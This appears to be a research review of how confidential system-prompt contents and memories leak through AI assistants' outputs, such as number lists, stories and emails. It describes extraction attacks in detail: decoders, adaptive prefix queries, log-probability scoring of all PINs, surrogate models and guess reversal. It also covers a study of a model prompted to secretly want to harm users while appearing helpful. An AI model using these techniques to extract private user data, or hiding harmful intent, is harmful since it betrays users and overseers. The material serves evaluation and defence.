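Still, few people use chatbots this way. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Nearly 80 per cent were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing, and about two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to change text that the user had supplied. Computer programming made up 4.2 per cent of messages. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* covers 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with the company's agent for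 office work. The largest category was business process and operations, which includes tasks such as compiling scattered updates.

The adaptive attack is easier to notice than a request for a single list, because it takes four requests for a hundred numbers each, and every request fixes one more leading digit. A customer of a company chatbot could send these requests without anyone reading them. If a stranger emailed them to someone's personal assistant, they would look odd to anyone who checked the mailbox, and a simple rule could detect the growing prefix. The 82 per cent figure therefore describes what an attacker can learn from requests that a model accepts, which include many that people don't usually make.

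### One digit from real users' prompts

Fairoze and colleagues also tested requests they had not written. They put a single-digit secret in the system prompt of six of the models and sent them 178 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They had collected 200 prompts but dropped 22 because a failed run had saved placeholder text instead of answers.

For this test they used four decoders, each based on different features of an answer. The first counted digits, the second used the answer's length, the third used 22 measures of writing style, and the fourth used a *sentence embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the wording and meaning of a text. To rule out that the model was just writing the secret down, they reran the last three decoders after deleting every digit from the answers. The table shows how often each decoder found the secret. Random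 guessing would find it 10 per cent of the time.

| Model | Digit counts | Length, digits deleted | Style, digits deleted | Embedding, digits deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.8% | 71.3% | 32.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 57.5% | 36.3% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.3% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 41.3% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
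| GPT-5.4 nano | 11.3% | 26.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Deleting the digits barely changed most results. On Opus, counting digits was not statistically better than chance, but the embedding decoder found the secret 61 per cent of the time after the digits were deleted. The length of GPT-5.4 nano's answers revealed its digit more often than chance, even though its number lists had leaked little. When the researchers shuffled the secrets and retrained the decoders, none of the 42 results differed significantly from chance.

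This is the best evidence that ordinary requests can leak a number. By Fano's inequality, a decoder that identifies one of ten equally likely digits 61 per cent of the time must have at least 1.1 bits of information about the digit, about a third of the 3.3 bits needed to specify it.

But the test used only 80 cases, so the 61 per cent could be off by about 11 points either way. All ten possible secrets had also occurred in training. Deleting the characters 0 to 9 leaves spelled-out numbers such as "seven", which the embedding decoder could have used. A secret might also change how many items the model puts in a list, which would affect the length of the answer. That would still be a leak, but it would depend on the secret being a small number and might not carry over to a PIN.

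The result is also hard to reconcile with the open-ended templates, where the researchers found no leak from two-digit secrets. A single digit may influence prose more than a longer number, or the general-purpose decoder may have missed patterns in length and style that the specialised ones caught. Running the specialised decoders on real prompts with four-digit secrets would help to explain the difference. Until someone does, the 61 per cent for one digit can't be used to calculate a success rate for a whole PIN.

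### Reusing a decoder, and what it costs

An attacker may not know which model an assistant runs on, so Fairoze and colleagues tested each model's two-digit decoder on the answers of all the others. Decoders transferred partly among five models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the two Geminis). The decoder trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro left 4.9 bits of uncertainty about Opus's secrets, compared with 4.2 bits for the decoder trained on Opus and 6.6 bits with no leak. Decoders recovered almost nothing from the other three models' answers in this test. In general, decoders trained on the leakier models transferred better.

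The 4.2 bits for Opus is an average over three training runs of a standard decoder, while the best case for Opus was 2.06 bits. A two-digit secret contains about 6.6 bits, so the standard decoder recovered about 2.4 of them and the best decoder about 4.6.

The cost of practice depends on the model and the length of the secret. These are the researchers' figures at August 2026 list prices:

| Attack | Practice queries | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
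|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 digits, fixed requests | 10,000 | $7 | $134 | $523 |
| 4 digits, fixed requests | 10,000 | $14 | $250 | $572 |
| 4 digits, adaptive | 200,000 | $271 | $4,994 | $11,441 |
| 8 digits, adaptive | 400,000 | $999 | $18,146 | $33,374 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro costs the most because it writes about eight times as much hidden reasoning as visible text, and the customer pays for both. It is also the model on which the adaptive attack did worse than fixed requests, so an attacker would pay twenty times as much for about half the success rate. Spending $33,374 on eight digits would also be poor value, since no method got more than 41 per cent of the digits right.

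Some attackers could spend less, because the decoders for the leakier models stopped improving on two-digit secrets after 200 to 400 practice secrets. Collecting those takes at most 4,000 queries, which cost about $3 for Flash-Lite. But 10,000 queries cover only one template, with ten answers for each of 1,000 secrets. An attacker who didn't know which template worked best would have to test several, and trying all 18 would take 180,000 queries. The table also leaves out the cost of the computers needed to train the decoders. Spending more does not help against the resistant models, where two-digit accuracy stayed at chance however many practice secrets the decoder had.

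On most of the models, though not on Gemini 3.1 Pro, how well a decoder works depends heavily on the wording of the confidentiality instruction. An attacker who practised with one wording could therefore find that a company's assistant, running on the same model with a different wording, leaks much less.

### Repeats and newer models

No other group appears to have published a repeat of the digit experiments on commercial models. The experiments can no longer be repeated exactly on Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, because xAI retired both in May 2026 and now redirects requests for them to other models without notice. For the same reason, later tests by Fairoze and colleagues, including the one with real users' prompts, cover only six models.

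The closest independent evidence comes from Bhardwaj and colleagues, who detected PINs in lists of integers from three small open models. They leave text-only attacks to future work, so their study provides evidence that the effect exists but little about the success rates on Opus or Gemini.

*Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* comes closer to the commercial setting. Its attacker sends harmless queries and uses a weaker model to stand in for the target. With access to text alone, the attack succeeded up to 80 per cent of the time on vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and it improved with more queries. The reported maximum for text-only language models was 100 per cent, but that attacker had more access. These figures are also best cases, and they concern hidden context in general, so they can't confirm the digit results.

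It is unclear whether newer models leak more. Fairoze and colleagues argue that more capable models do. As one piece of evidence, they compare eight models' scores on Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, with the variety of digits in the models' answers. Higher-ranked models produced less varied digits, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The researchers call this result suggestive. The correlation loses statistical significance if either Opus 4.6 or Flash-Lite is removed, and digit variety is only an indirect sign of a leak. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano came out in the same month but behaved very differently, so release date alone is a poor predictor of whether a model leaks.

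## What changes when the attacker can run the same model, or a similar one?

An attacker who can run the victim's model can compute how probable an answer is under each possible secret, so they don't need a trained decoder or practice queries. Fairoze and colleagues therefore describe their text-only results as a lower bound on what someone with access to the model could extract. In the main test of this stronger attack, in November 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered 24 of 50 four-digit PINs exactly, using about twenty lists of random numbers for each PIN. They mainly attacked Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

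### How to score a PIN

The attacker starts with number lists that the victim's assistant wrote, and tests each candidate PIN against them:

1. The attacker copies the victim's system prompt and inserts a candidate, such as 0000.
2. The attacker gives the model this prompt, the request and the first list. The model writes nothing new. At each point in the list, the software records the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next.
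3. The attacker takes the logarithm of each probability and averages the logarithms over the list.
4. The attacker repeats this for the other lists and adds up the averages.
5. The attacker does the same for 0001, 0002 and so on up to 9999, then ranks the PINs by their totals.

In symbols, for a candidate PIN s and a list y made of T tokens:

ℓ(y; s) = (1/T) × [log P(y₁ | s) + log P(y₂ | s, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | s, all earlier tokens)]

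The total for s is ℓ(list 1; s) + ℓ(list 2; s) + … + ℓ(list n; s), and the attacker guesses the PIN with the highest total.

The differences between candidates can be tiny. Suppose a list has 50 tokens, and its average log-probability per token is −1.50 with 7312 in the prompt and −1.52 with 4408. Over 50 tokens, that gap makes the list about 2.7 times as probable with 7312. One list is weak evidence, because with 10,000 candidate PINs, many wrong ones will fit it well by chance. But the same wrong PIN rarely fits many lists by chance, so the true one tends to rise in the ranking as the attacker collects more lists.

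An attacker with the model's weights is very close to the best possible attacker in the guessing game, which a trained decoder can only approximate. The attacker needs only the probabilities of the lists it already has, and it can compute those directly by running the model. If the attacker fails, it is therefore more likely that the lists held too little information than that the attacker read them badly.

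### From five candidates to ten thousand

The system prompt in the main experiment told Qwen3-8B that it was a helpful assistant, gave it the PIN as a password and told it not to reveal the password. The user asked for ten different random even numbers between 0 and 9999. The researchers ran the model at temperature 1 with its reasoning mode off, so the list was everything it wrote. Turning reasoning off helps the attacker. If a model's reasoning is hidden, someone who sees only the answer can't compute its exact probability, because that would require adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could have led to it.

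In the easier version of the task, the attacker had one list and chose from five options: the PINs 1234, 4321, 8675 and 3141, or no password. The method chose correctly for 193 of 250 lists (the 77.2 per cent reported earlier), against 20 per cent by guessing. Accuracy was lower, at 64.8 per cent, when the researchers asked for a longer list of 32 numbers of any kind. It averaged 68.7 per cent when they asked for lottery draws, software identifiers and similar sequences. Accuracy for the identifiers alone was 81.2 per cent, but more than half of them contained the PIN itself, so that figure mostly reflects direct disclosure.

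Picking one of five options takes only 2.3 bits of information, compared with 13.3 bits for finding an unknown four-digit PIN. Two of the four PINs, 1234 and 4321, are also common sequences, which may affect a model more than random digits would.

For the harder task, the researchers used twelve PINs to choose the method and the number of lists, then tested that choice once on fifty others. The true PIN ranked first out of 10,000 for 24 of the fifty, in the top five for 36 and in the top ten for 42. The rate of exact recovery was 48 per cent, but with only fifty PINs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 61 per cent. The top-five rate of 72 per cent is more relevant if a login allows five attempts before it locks.

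By Fano's inequality, guessing one of 10,000 equally likely PINs correctly 48 per cent of the time requires at least 5.4 bits of information, or about 0.27 bits per list of ten numbers. The idealised model that only avoids its own PIN would leak about 0.0014 bits per list.

### PINs that the search never scored

Scoring all 10,000 PINs on twenty lists would take 200,000 runs of the model for each secret. To save time, Bhardwaj and colleagues used a *beam search*, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each stage. This left roughly 250 to 320 PINs to score on every list, which takes at most about 6,400 runs, not counting the search itself.

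The shortcut can't recover a PIN that never enters the pool. Four of the fifty correct PINs never did, and the researchers counted all four as failures. Another four entered the pool but ranked outside the top ten. Scoring every PIN could have added at most four exact recoveries to the 24. It could also have removed some, because a wrong PIN outside the pool might have scored higher than the right one.

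On the twelve development PINs, the researchers compared this search with another that scored all 10,000 candidates on a few lists and then rescored the best 200 on every list. The two searches missed different PINs. An attacker who alternated between their rankings would have found eight of the twelve within two guesses and eleven within five. The researchers had also used these twelve PINs to tune the method, so this result is weaker evidence than the test on fifty.

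### Removing the near copies

Small models sometimes copy a password into their output, which would make the attack trivial. So for the 10,000-PIN test, the researchers discarded every list that contained the true PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. For a PIN with four different digits, this rules out 60 of the 10,000 possible numbers. In the five-way test, accuracy stayed above 73 per cent after the same filtering, so copying explains little of that result.

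The filter probably made the attack harder, because a real attacker would keep the lists that contain the PIN and benefit from them. The exact PIN appeared in about 2 per cent of Qwen's lists of ten. A model that picked uniformly would include any particular even number in 0.2 per cent of them, and should never include an odd one. Qwen therefore seems to write its PIN more often than chance, while the idealised model never writes it.

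An attacker couldn't apply this filter, because it requires knowing the PIN. It is a tool for evaluating the leak, not a defence. A company that knew the PIN could block the same lists, but all 24 exact recoveries came from lists that had passed the filter. Blocking would also leave its own pattern. In the idealised model, a gap of 60 numbers carries about 0.0087 bits per number written, compared with 0.00014 for a gap of one. The simple count of numbers needed to find a four-digit PIN would fall from 92,000 to about 1,500.

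### Weaker results on other open models

The researchers repeated the experiment on two other small models, Phi-3.5-Mini from Microsoft and OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model scored its own lists. The first test used one list and seven options (six PINs or no password), and the second was a search for the whole PIN.

| Model | One list, seven options | Whole PIN |
|---|---|---|
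| Qwen3-8B | 68.6% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 59.1% | 1 of 6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 44.3% | 0 of 6 |
| Guessing | 14.3% | 0.01% |

All three models leak enough for the attacker to beat guessing by a wide margin when there are seven options, but only Qwen has been clearly shown to leak a whole PIN. Phi's single success in six trials is unlikely to be luck, since guessing would produce a success in only about 0.06 per cent of such tests, but it is too little data to estimate the true rate well. OLMo's lack of any successes is also weak evidence, because an attack that works a third of the time would still fail all six trials about 9 per cent of the time.

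The attacker's success depends on the request as well as the model. Even with the weights, the attacker did no better than guessing when the request was to list the integers from 1 to 10, which produced nearly identical answers. Stronger secrecy instructions lowered the attacker's five-way accuracy on Qwen, but it stayed above chance.

### When a different model does the scoring

An attacker who lacks the victim's weights may still have those of another model. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this case by using Phi and OLMo to score lists that Qwen had written. Both did much worse than Qwen itself, which got 68.6 per cent. The paper gives no exact figures for Phi or OLMo, so it is unclear whether they did better than guessing, or by how much.

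Scoring Qwen's lists with Phi works only if a PIN changes both models' probabilities in similar ways. Suppose that 7312 in the prompt makes Qwen write more numbers beginning with 4, but makes Phi write more beginning with 8. Phi will then give Qwen's lists a low score under 7312, even though 7312 is the correct PIN. Differences between the models that don't depend on the PIN leave the ranking unchanged. If Phi rarely writes 4182 whatever the PIN, for example, a list containing 4182 gets a lower score under every PIN.

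In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) measured how much detection weakens as the model scoring the answers becomes less like the model that wrote them. Olmo 3 Instruct (7 billion parameters) wrote two or three sentences of advice on everyday dilemmas, such as what to do with too much change from a cashier. In some runs, a hidden prompt gave it a secret desire to harm the user but told it to behave helpfully. In others, it had no such prompt. Filters removed any answer that looked suspicious.

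Several models then scored the answers. Some were *base models*, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The assistant models scored each answer under the real system prompts, while the base models had only a short description of each kind of assistant. Amram added up the evidence from thirty answers at a time and reported the probability that a set from the secretly harmful assistant would outrank a set from the ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

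| Scorer | Score on thirty of Olmo's answers |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct, which wrote the answers | 1.00 |
| Olmo 3 base model | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 base model | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 0.61 |

Phi, an assistant from a different family than Qwen, did worst, although it had the exact prompts. Amram suggests that base models resemble one another because they learn the same task from similar text, while later training makes the families less alike. That would fit Phi's poor results. Base models were not always much better than assistants, though. When the task was to tell a secretly harmful Qwen from a secretly friendly one, Olmo's base model scored 0.68 and its assistant 0.66.

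Having the right model is also not enough if the attacker only asks it which prompt produced the answers. When Amram showed Olmo 3 Instruct the two candidate prompts and asked it this, it scored 0.36, worse than guessing. The same model separated the two sets of answers perfectly when it computed probabilities instead.

### Can more answers make up for the wrong model?

The Olmo base model scored only 0.62 from a single answer, so it reached 0.94 mostly by adding up the evidence from thirty. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared outside scorers on one list at a time, so it is unclear whether Phi or OLMo would have done better with many lists. If the evidence in each answer is independent, a scorer's signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of answers. By that rule, a scorer that reaches 0.61 after thirty answers would need roughly 900 to reach 0.94.

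The rule works only if the errors cancel out, but a different model's errors can also consistently favour one hypothesis. In several of Amram's comparisons, the base model's summed scores favoured the same hypothesis whichever one was true. This bias doesn't affect the scores in the table, because they compare sets of answers with each other. An attacker with one victim has no second set to compare, so the bias stays in the total and grows with every answer added.

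Amram found a way to correct most of this error. An auditor who can query the target can give it each candidate prompt, score the resulting answers and measure how far the scores lean toward one candidate. The correction worked when it was based on the target's own answers and the same pair of hypotheses, but not when it was based on another model's answers. An attacker could do the same with a commercial model by inserting made-up secrets, but would then need the practice queries again.

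The number of candidates remains a harder problem. When Amram offered six possible hidden prompts, the Olmo base model picked the right one from thirty answers 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent by guessing. The model that wrote the answers, which was built on that base model, identified every hidden intention from ten answers. If the base model makes that many mistakes among six options, an untrained stand-in from another family is unlikely to find one PIN among ten thousand.

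### A weaker model as a stand-in

This makes the results of *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, look surprising. With only a weaker stand-in model, or *surrogate*, its attacker reached success rates of up to 80 per cent on vision-language models from text alone. With grey-box access, which usually means extra information such as token probabilities, the maximum rose to 100 per cent.

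The abstract doesn't describe how the attack uses the surrogate or give the number of possible secrets it must choose among. Without that number, the success rates can't be compared with those for PIN recovery, because 80 per cent would be modest with two options and extraordinary with ten thousand. The abstract also gives no text-only success rate for ordinary language models, the kind Bhardwaj and colleagues tested.

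An attacker can use the surrogate in two ways. One is to have it score the target's answers without further training, as Phi did with Qwen's lists. The other is to train it first on the target's answers when given made-up secrets, so that it learns how the target behaves. Fairoze and colleagues trained their decoders this way, which is how small Qwen models could recover two-digit secrets from the answers of the far stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

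The success of weak surrogates is therefore compatible with the poor transfer between open models. A small model can infer what is in a much stronger model's context after training on that model's answers, and without that training it can sometimes tell a few very different contexts apart. Neither result implies that an attacker can download an arbitrary open model and use it to infer a PIN from the numbers a commercial assistant produces.

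### Unknown prompts and private weights

Even with the right weights, the attacker has to closely reproduce the victim's prompt. Bhardwaj and colleagues used a prompt of only three short sentences. A real system prompt may be many pages long, and an assistant's context may also hold memory files and earlier messages that the attacker has never seen.

The attacker may not need the exact wording of the hidden prompt. In another of Amram's experiments, hidden prompts told Olmo 3 Instruct to love owls or to love trains, and the same model then scored its answers using reworded versions of those prompts. The rewording lowered the test's score on single answers by 0.09 to 0.28, but with thirty answers the score still reached at least 0.98. That test had only two candidates, with very different meanings. Telling 7312 from 7313 depends on much finer differences, which a wrong guess about the rest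 of the prompt could easily hide.

A company can also train an open model further and keep the new weights private. The attacker can then run the original open model, a close relative of the victim's. The Olmo base model's score of 0.94 suggests that an attacker using a relative can still detect much of the signal when there are two candidates and thirty answers, but neither Amram nor Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to recover a PIN with a related model.

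## Do secrets also leak through stories, emails and other prose?

Most of what an assistant sends to other people is prose, and prose can leak a secret if the secret's meaning affects what the model writes about. Holtzman and West showed this in May 2026 by giving models a secret word and asking them for a story. With the leakiest model, a reader who saw two stories could tell which one went with a given word 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Personal facts are harder to detect in routine emails, but Fairoze and colleagues trained a decoder that detected them more often than chance.

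### Stories with a secret word behind them

An irrelevant word in a prompt often influences what a language model writes. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) called this *semantic leakage*. In one example, they told GPT-4o that a man liked koalas and left it to fill in his favourite food. It wrote "eucalyptus leaves". Nothing in that prompt was confidential, so Holtzman and West tested whether telling a model to keep the word secret would stop the effect.

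The system prompt gave the model a secret word and told it not to mention the word, refer to it or hint at it. The user's message then asked for a story of five to eight paragraphs. The fifteen secret words were five objects such as "violin" and "lighthouse", five abstractions such as "patience" and "entropy", and five neutral words such as "invoice" and "Tuesday". No story contained its secret word.

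The researchers measured the leak in two ways. In the naming test, a guesser read one story and had up to twenty attempts to name the secret word, and it could see its earlier wrong guesses. In the two-story test, the guesser saw two stories with different secrets and had to pick the one whose secret was a given word. The guesser was the same model that wrote the stories, and it was not trained on examples. Some guessers favoured whichever story came first, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders.

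The table gives the results. Its last two columns come from a stricter instruction, which told models to avoid every association with the word.

| Model | Exact word named, of 30 | Two-story test | Two-story test, stricter instruction | Same, with choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8 | 79.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
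| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 44.6% | 21.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 91.2% |

Some stories describe the secret word almost directly. When the secret was "violin", Sonnet wrote about "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant" and a heroine who tightened the strings and picked up a bow. When it was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The guesser named both words on the first attempt. It needed nine attempts to name "cactus" from a story about a woman who drives through the desert to a greenhouse full of succulents.

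The naming test is much harder than the two-story test because the guesser must find one word among thousands. In the two-story test, the guesser already has the word and only needs the right story to resemble it slightly more than the other. The guesser named only one of Grok's secret words but picked the right story 64 per cent of the time.

The secrecy instruction reduced the leak on most models. Without it, Llama, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 scored between 97 and 100 per cent in the two-story test. Opus scored 78 per cent with or without it.

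### How a score below chance can reveal a secret

GPT-5.4 scored 42 per cent in the two-story test, which is worse than chance. But if a guesser is reliably wrong, an attacker can reverse its answers. Someone who always picked the story that GPT-5.4 rejected would have been right 58 per cent of the time.

Accuracy also varied greatly between words. GPT-5.4 was always right when the word was "entropy" and always wrong when it was "bracket". An attacker who had learned this pattern from practice stories would do better than 58 per cent by reversing the answers only for words like "bracket".

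GPT-5.4's 42 per cent could still be partly luck. Holtzman and West ran 420 trials per model and treated them as independent. Fifteen words make 105 pairs, and running each pair in both orders, with each word as the target, makes exactly 420 trials. So each model appears to have written only one story per word, and a single untypical story would affect 56 trials. If the secrets had no effect, the standard deviation of a score would be about 8 points, compared with 2.4 for independent trials. GPT-5.4's score is only one standard deviation below 50 on the larger figure. It also scored 41 and 33 per cent on two other sets of words, which makes a real effect more likely. The scores near 79 per cent are too high for luck to explain on either calculation.

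Those high scores depend on the words used. One of the other sets contained fifteen nouns, such as "panel" and "processing", drawn at random from a frequency list of American English. The four leakiest models scored between 60 and 70 per cent on these, compared with the earlier 71 to 79 per cent. The researchers suggest this is because random nouns have less distinctive meanings. For the remaining set, each model chose its own words, and the same four models scored between 63 and 78 per cent.

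A different model can also identify the secret word from a story. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 87 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for DeepSeek itself. But other models were much worse than Qwen at inferring PINs from Qwen's number lists. The difference probably arises because any reader can connect a story about music with a violin, while a PIN affects each model's choice of numbers differently. This may also explain why Fairoze and colleagues found no trace of two-digit secrets in open-ended text, since a number like 47 doesn't suggest a setting or a plot.

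### Essays, jokes and the place of the secret

Holtzman and West repeated the two-story test with other kinds of writing, and then with the word in the user's message instead of the system prompt.

| Model | Stories | Long jokes | Essays | Short jokes | Stories, word in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 56.7% | 71.4% | 50.0% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 59.8% | 53.3% | 45.7% | 79.5% |
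| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 70.0% | 51.2% | 54.8% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 71.9% | 45.2% | 50.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 43.3% | 49.5% | 50.0% | 55.5% |

Length alone doesn't explain the differences. The essays averaged about 380 words and the stories about 450, yet only Llama's essays clearly leaked. The models could choose their own essay topics, and Llama's choices revealed its secret. When the secret was "violin", it wrote about the power of live music. The researchers suggest that the fixed form of a five-paragraph essay gives a theme less room to develop. DeepSeek's and Sonnet's long jokes, which were as long as the stories, leaked clearly.

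The guesser did no better than chance on short jokes, which averaged 12 words. Opus told the same stock joke for eleven of the fifteen secrets (scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything) and a joke about a library for the other four.

Holtzman and West's own examples suggest that short jokes can leak secrets, contrary to their conclusion. When Opus had no secret word, it told the library joke all fifteen times, so anyone who received the atoms joke could suspect that the prompt contained a secret word. However, the difference might also come from the no-secret prompt, which told Opus that it was a creative writer. If Opus always told the same joke for the same word, the joke would also show whether the secret was one of the eleven words or one of the four. That gives about 0.84 of the 3.9 bits needed to identify one word among fifteen. A guesser that looks for a connection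 in meaning can't use this clue, because atoms have nothing to do with violins, but a decoder trained on Opus's jokes could. Testing this would take many jokes per word, and the study seems to have collected only one.

Moving the word to the user's message raised all five models' scores, although Opus's rose by only about a point. A user can already read their own message, so this matters mainly when an assistant's software adds retrieved documents or memories to that message.

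### Hiding the word pushes the story away from it

Under the stricter instruction, the model had to make sure nobody could guess the word, write about something completely unrelated, and avoid any theme, image or word choice that someone could connect with the secret.

Six of the seven models then scored far below 50 per cent, because the guesser looks for a resemblance to the secret word and the right story now resembled it less than the other story did. A story that is unusually far from the secret word also leaks information about it. With "patience" as its secret, for example, Opus wrote about a furious man who smashes a plate against a wall and drives off at more than ninety miles an hour.

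Reversing the guesser's choices recovers most of the signal. The reversed guesses are right 75 per cent of the time for Opus, close to the 78 per cent scored under the ordinary instruction. For GPT-5.4 they are right 91 per cent of the time, so the model that had seemed among the safest is now the one whose secrets are the easiest to guess. For DeepSeek, accuracy is close to chance whether or not the guesses are reversed.

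To use this, an attacker has to know which way the story leans. If Opus was equally likely to have received either instruction, an attacker who always trusted the guesser would be right only 52 per cent of the time, because the two effects nearly cancel out. An attacker who knew the instruction could find the direction by practising with made-up words. Holtzman and West also told the guesser to look for topics the writer seemed to have avoided, which raised the score to 60 per cent for Opus and 70 per cent for Grok. The other models they tested this way stayed below 50 per cent.

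The stricter instruction did protect the exact word. Across seven models, the guesser named 45 of 210 words under the ordinary instruction and only 2 under the strict one. A story about a violent man suggests that the secret isn't violence, but leaves thousands of other possibilities. An attacker with a shortlist has a much easier task. For example, someone who wants to know which of two companies a firm plans to buy only has to decide which name the text avoids.

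Avoidance can also show up across several stories, just as it does when 73 never appears in a list of random numbers. Under the strict instruction, Sonnet set ten or eleven of its fifteen stories in a lighthouse, including those for "violin", "copper" and "entropy". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. One story without a lighthouse is weak evidence, but if two-thirds of Sonnet's stories normally have one, three in a row without one would happen by chance only about one time in 27.

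### Personal facts in routine emails

In these experiments, the secret word was almost the only thing in the prompt. A real assistant's memory may hold hundreds of facts, many of them irrelevant to the email it is writing. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests for this situation. The tests are based on *contextual integrity*, the idea that whether sharing a fact violates privacy depends on who receives it and why. For example, a diagnosis may be appropriate in a message to a doctor but not in one to a landlord.

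*CIMemories* contains ten invented people with about 147 facts each, and tasks such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. GPT-5 judged which facts each task needed and which would be out of place, taking the viewpoints of three kinds of people, from the very private to the unconcerned. The researchers kept only the judgements on which all three agreed, then had models write the message for each task five times. The share of facts that appeared at least once where they didn't belong ranged from 15 per cent for GPT-4o to 69 per cent for Qwen3 32B.

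These are direct disclosures, and they accumulate over many messages. With one message per task, GPT-5 had misplaced 0.1 per cent of the facts after one task and 9.6 per cent after forty. With five messages per task, the figure reached 25 per cent.

Fairoze and colleagues used the same material to test whether a message can reveal facts it doesn't state. They took fifteen facts from one of the profiles, put random selections of them in the context of Claude Opus 4.6 and gave it the *CIMemories* tasks. They then trained a small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model to decide from the resulting message whether each fact had been in the context. For comparison, they asked DeepSeek-R1 to judge whether the message stated the fact.

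| | Decoder | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Facts detected when present | 63.8% | 8.2% |
| Advantage | 0.319 | 0.058 |
| Facts detected when both raise false alarms 2.4% of the time | 14.0% | 8.2% |

If a fact is as likely to be present as absent, an advantage of 0.319 means the decoder is right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the judge. Much of this lead comes from the decoder reporting facts as present more readily than the judge does. It wrongly reported about 32 per cent of absent facts as present. When the researchers made it as cautious as the judge, it found 1.7 times as many facts as the judge but missed 86 per cent of those that were present.

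### An email about productivity

In one example, Opus had to explain changes in a worker's productivity to a performance review committee. Its context included the facts that the user had taken four days off work to attend court and had read two publications about adoption.

The email mentions an inheritance dispute and the four days of leave, so both the judge and the decoder detected the first fact. It then describes a productivity score of 92 out of 100, a new assignment and a daily routine that begins at 6.30 a.m. The published excerpt contains nothing about adoption or reading, so the judge missed the second fact, but the decoder reported it correctly.

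The researchers don't identify what in the email led the decoder to that answer. The publications may have slightly changed which other facts Opus mentioned or how it described them. The decoder may also have been right by chance, since it answers yes for nearly a third of absent facts. The evidence for the leak comes from the average over many messages, and a single correct answer adds little to it.

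Even a correct answer reveals only that the fact was in the context. The decoder's output was a yes or no about one of fifteen facts that the researchers had already written down and trained it on. It didn't extract the titles from the email. An attacker would need to guess in advance what a stranger's memory file might contain.

All fifteen facts also belonged to one invented person, so the test can't show how well the method works on other people. Facts within a profile are closely connected, too. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) doesn't use *CIMemories* for its main experiments, partly because many of the memories depend on one another and don't always make sense alone. The trace one fact leaves may therefore depend on which other facts are in the profile.

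The comparison with the judge probably makes the hidden leak look larger than it is. In the original *CIMemories* tests, the judge had to ignore any fact that a message only implied or partly stated. Fairoze and colleagues used a variant that likewise looked for explicit repetition. Some of the facts that only their decoder detected may therefore have been obvious to an attentive person.

### What a human reader would notice

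Any recipient can notice a fact that an email states outright. The email to the review committee included the user's blood pressure and the case number of the inheritance dispute. Commercial assistants also leak private details in emails. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, gave commercial assistants details about invented users and found a leakage rate of 31.9 per cent in a trial of emails that Gemini sent to third parties.

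A person could also work out many facts that an assistant never states. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five recent models reply to routine requests about travel, meals and meetings. The memories stored about the users contained records that pointed to a health condition, a religion or money trouble. Another model, with no special training, then read each reply and guessed the sensitive fact. For example, a request for low-salt food suggested high blood pressure, and a request for blackout curtains and a room away from the lifts suggested insomnia.

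When the system prompt told the models to protect privacy, three of them named the sensitive fact in less than 1 per cent of cases. The reader's top three guesses still included it in 16 to 25 per cent of cases, after the researchers subtracted the rate of such guesses for users whose memories lacked the fact. Each case covered five replies and counted as a leak if any of them revealed the fact, so the rate for a single email would be lower. These leaks fall between direct disclosure and statistical leakage, because the reply doesn't state the fact but someone with general knowledge can infer it.

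Other facts become visible only over several exchanges. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates the search for them. The program identifies a choice the assistant made that the request left open, such as recommending a restaurant that avoids meat. It then makes a different request, perhaps for catering, to test whether the same preference returns. It needs no practice on the target model and no information about which model the assistant uses. A patient person could run the same tests by hand.

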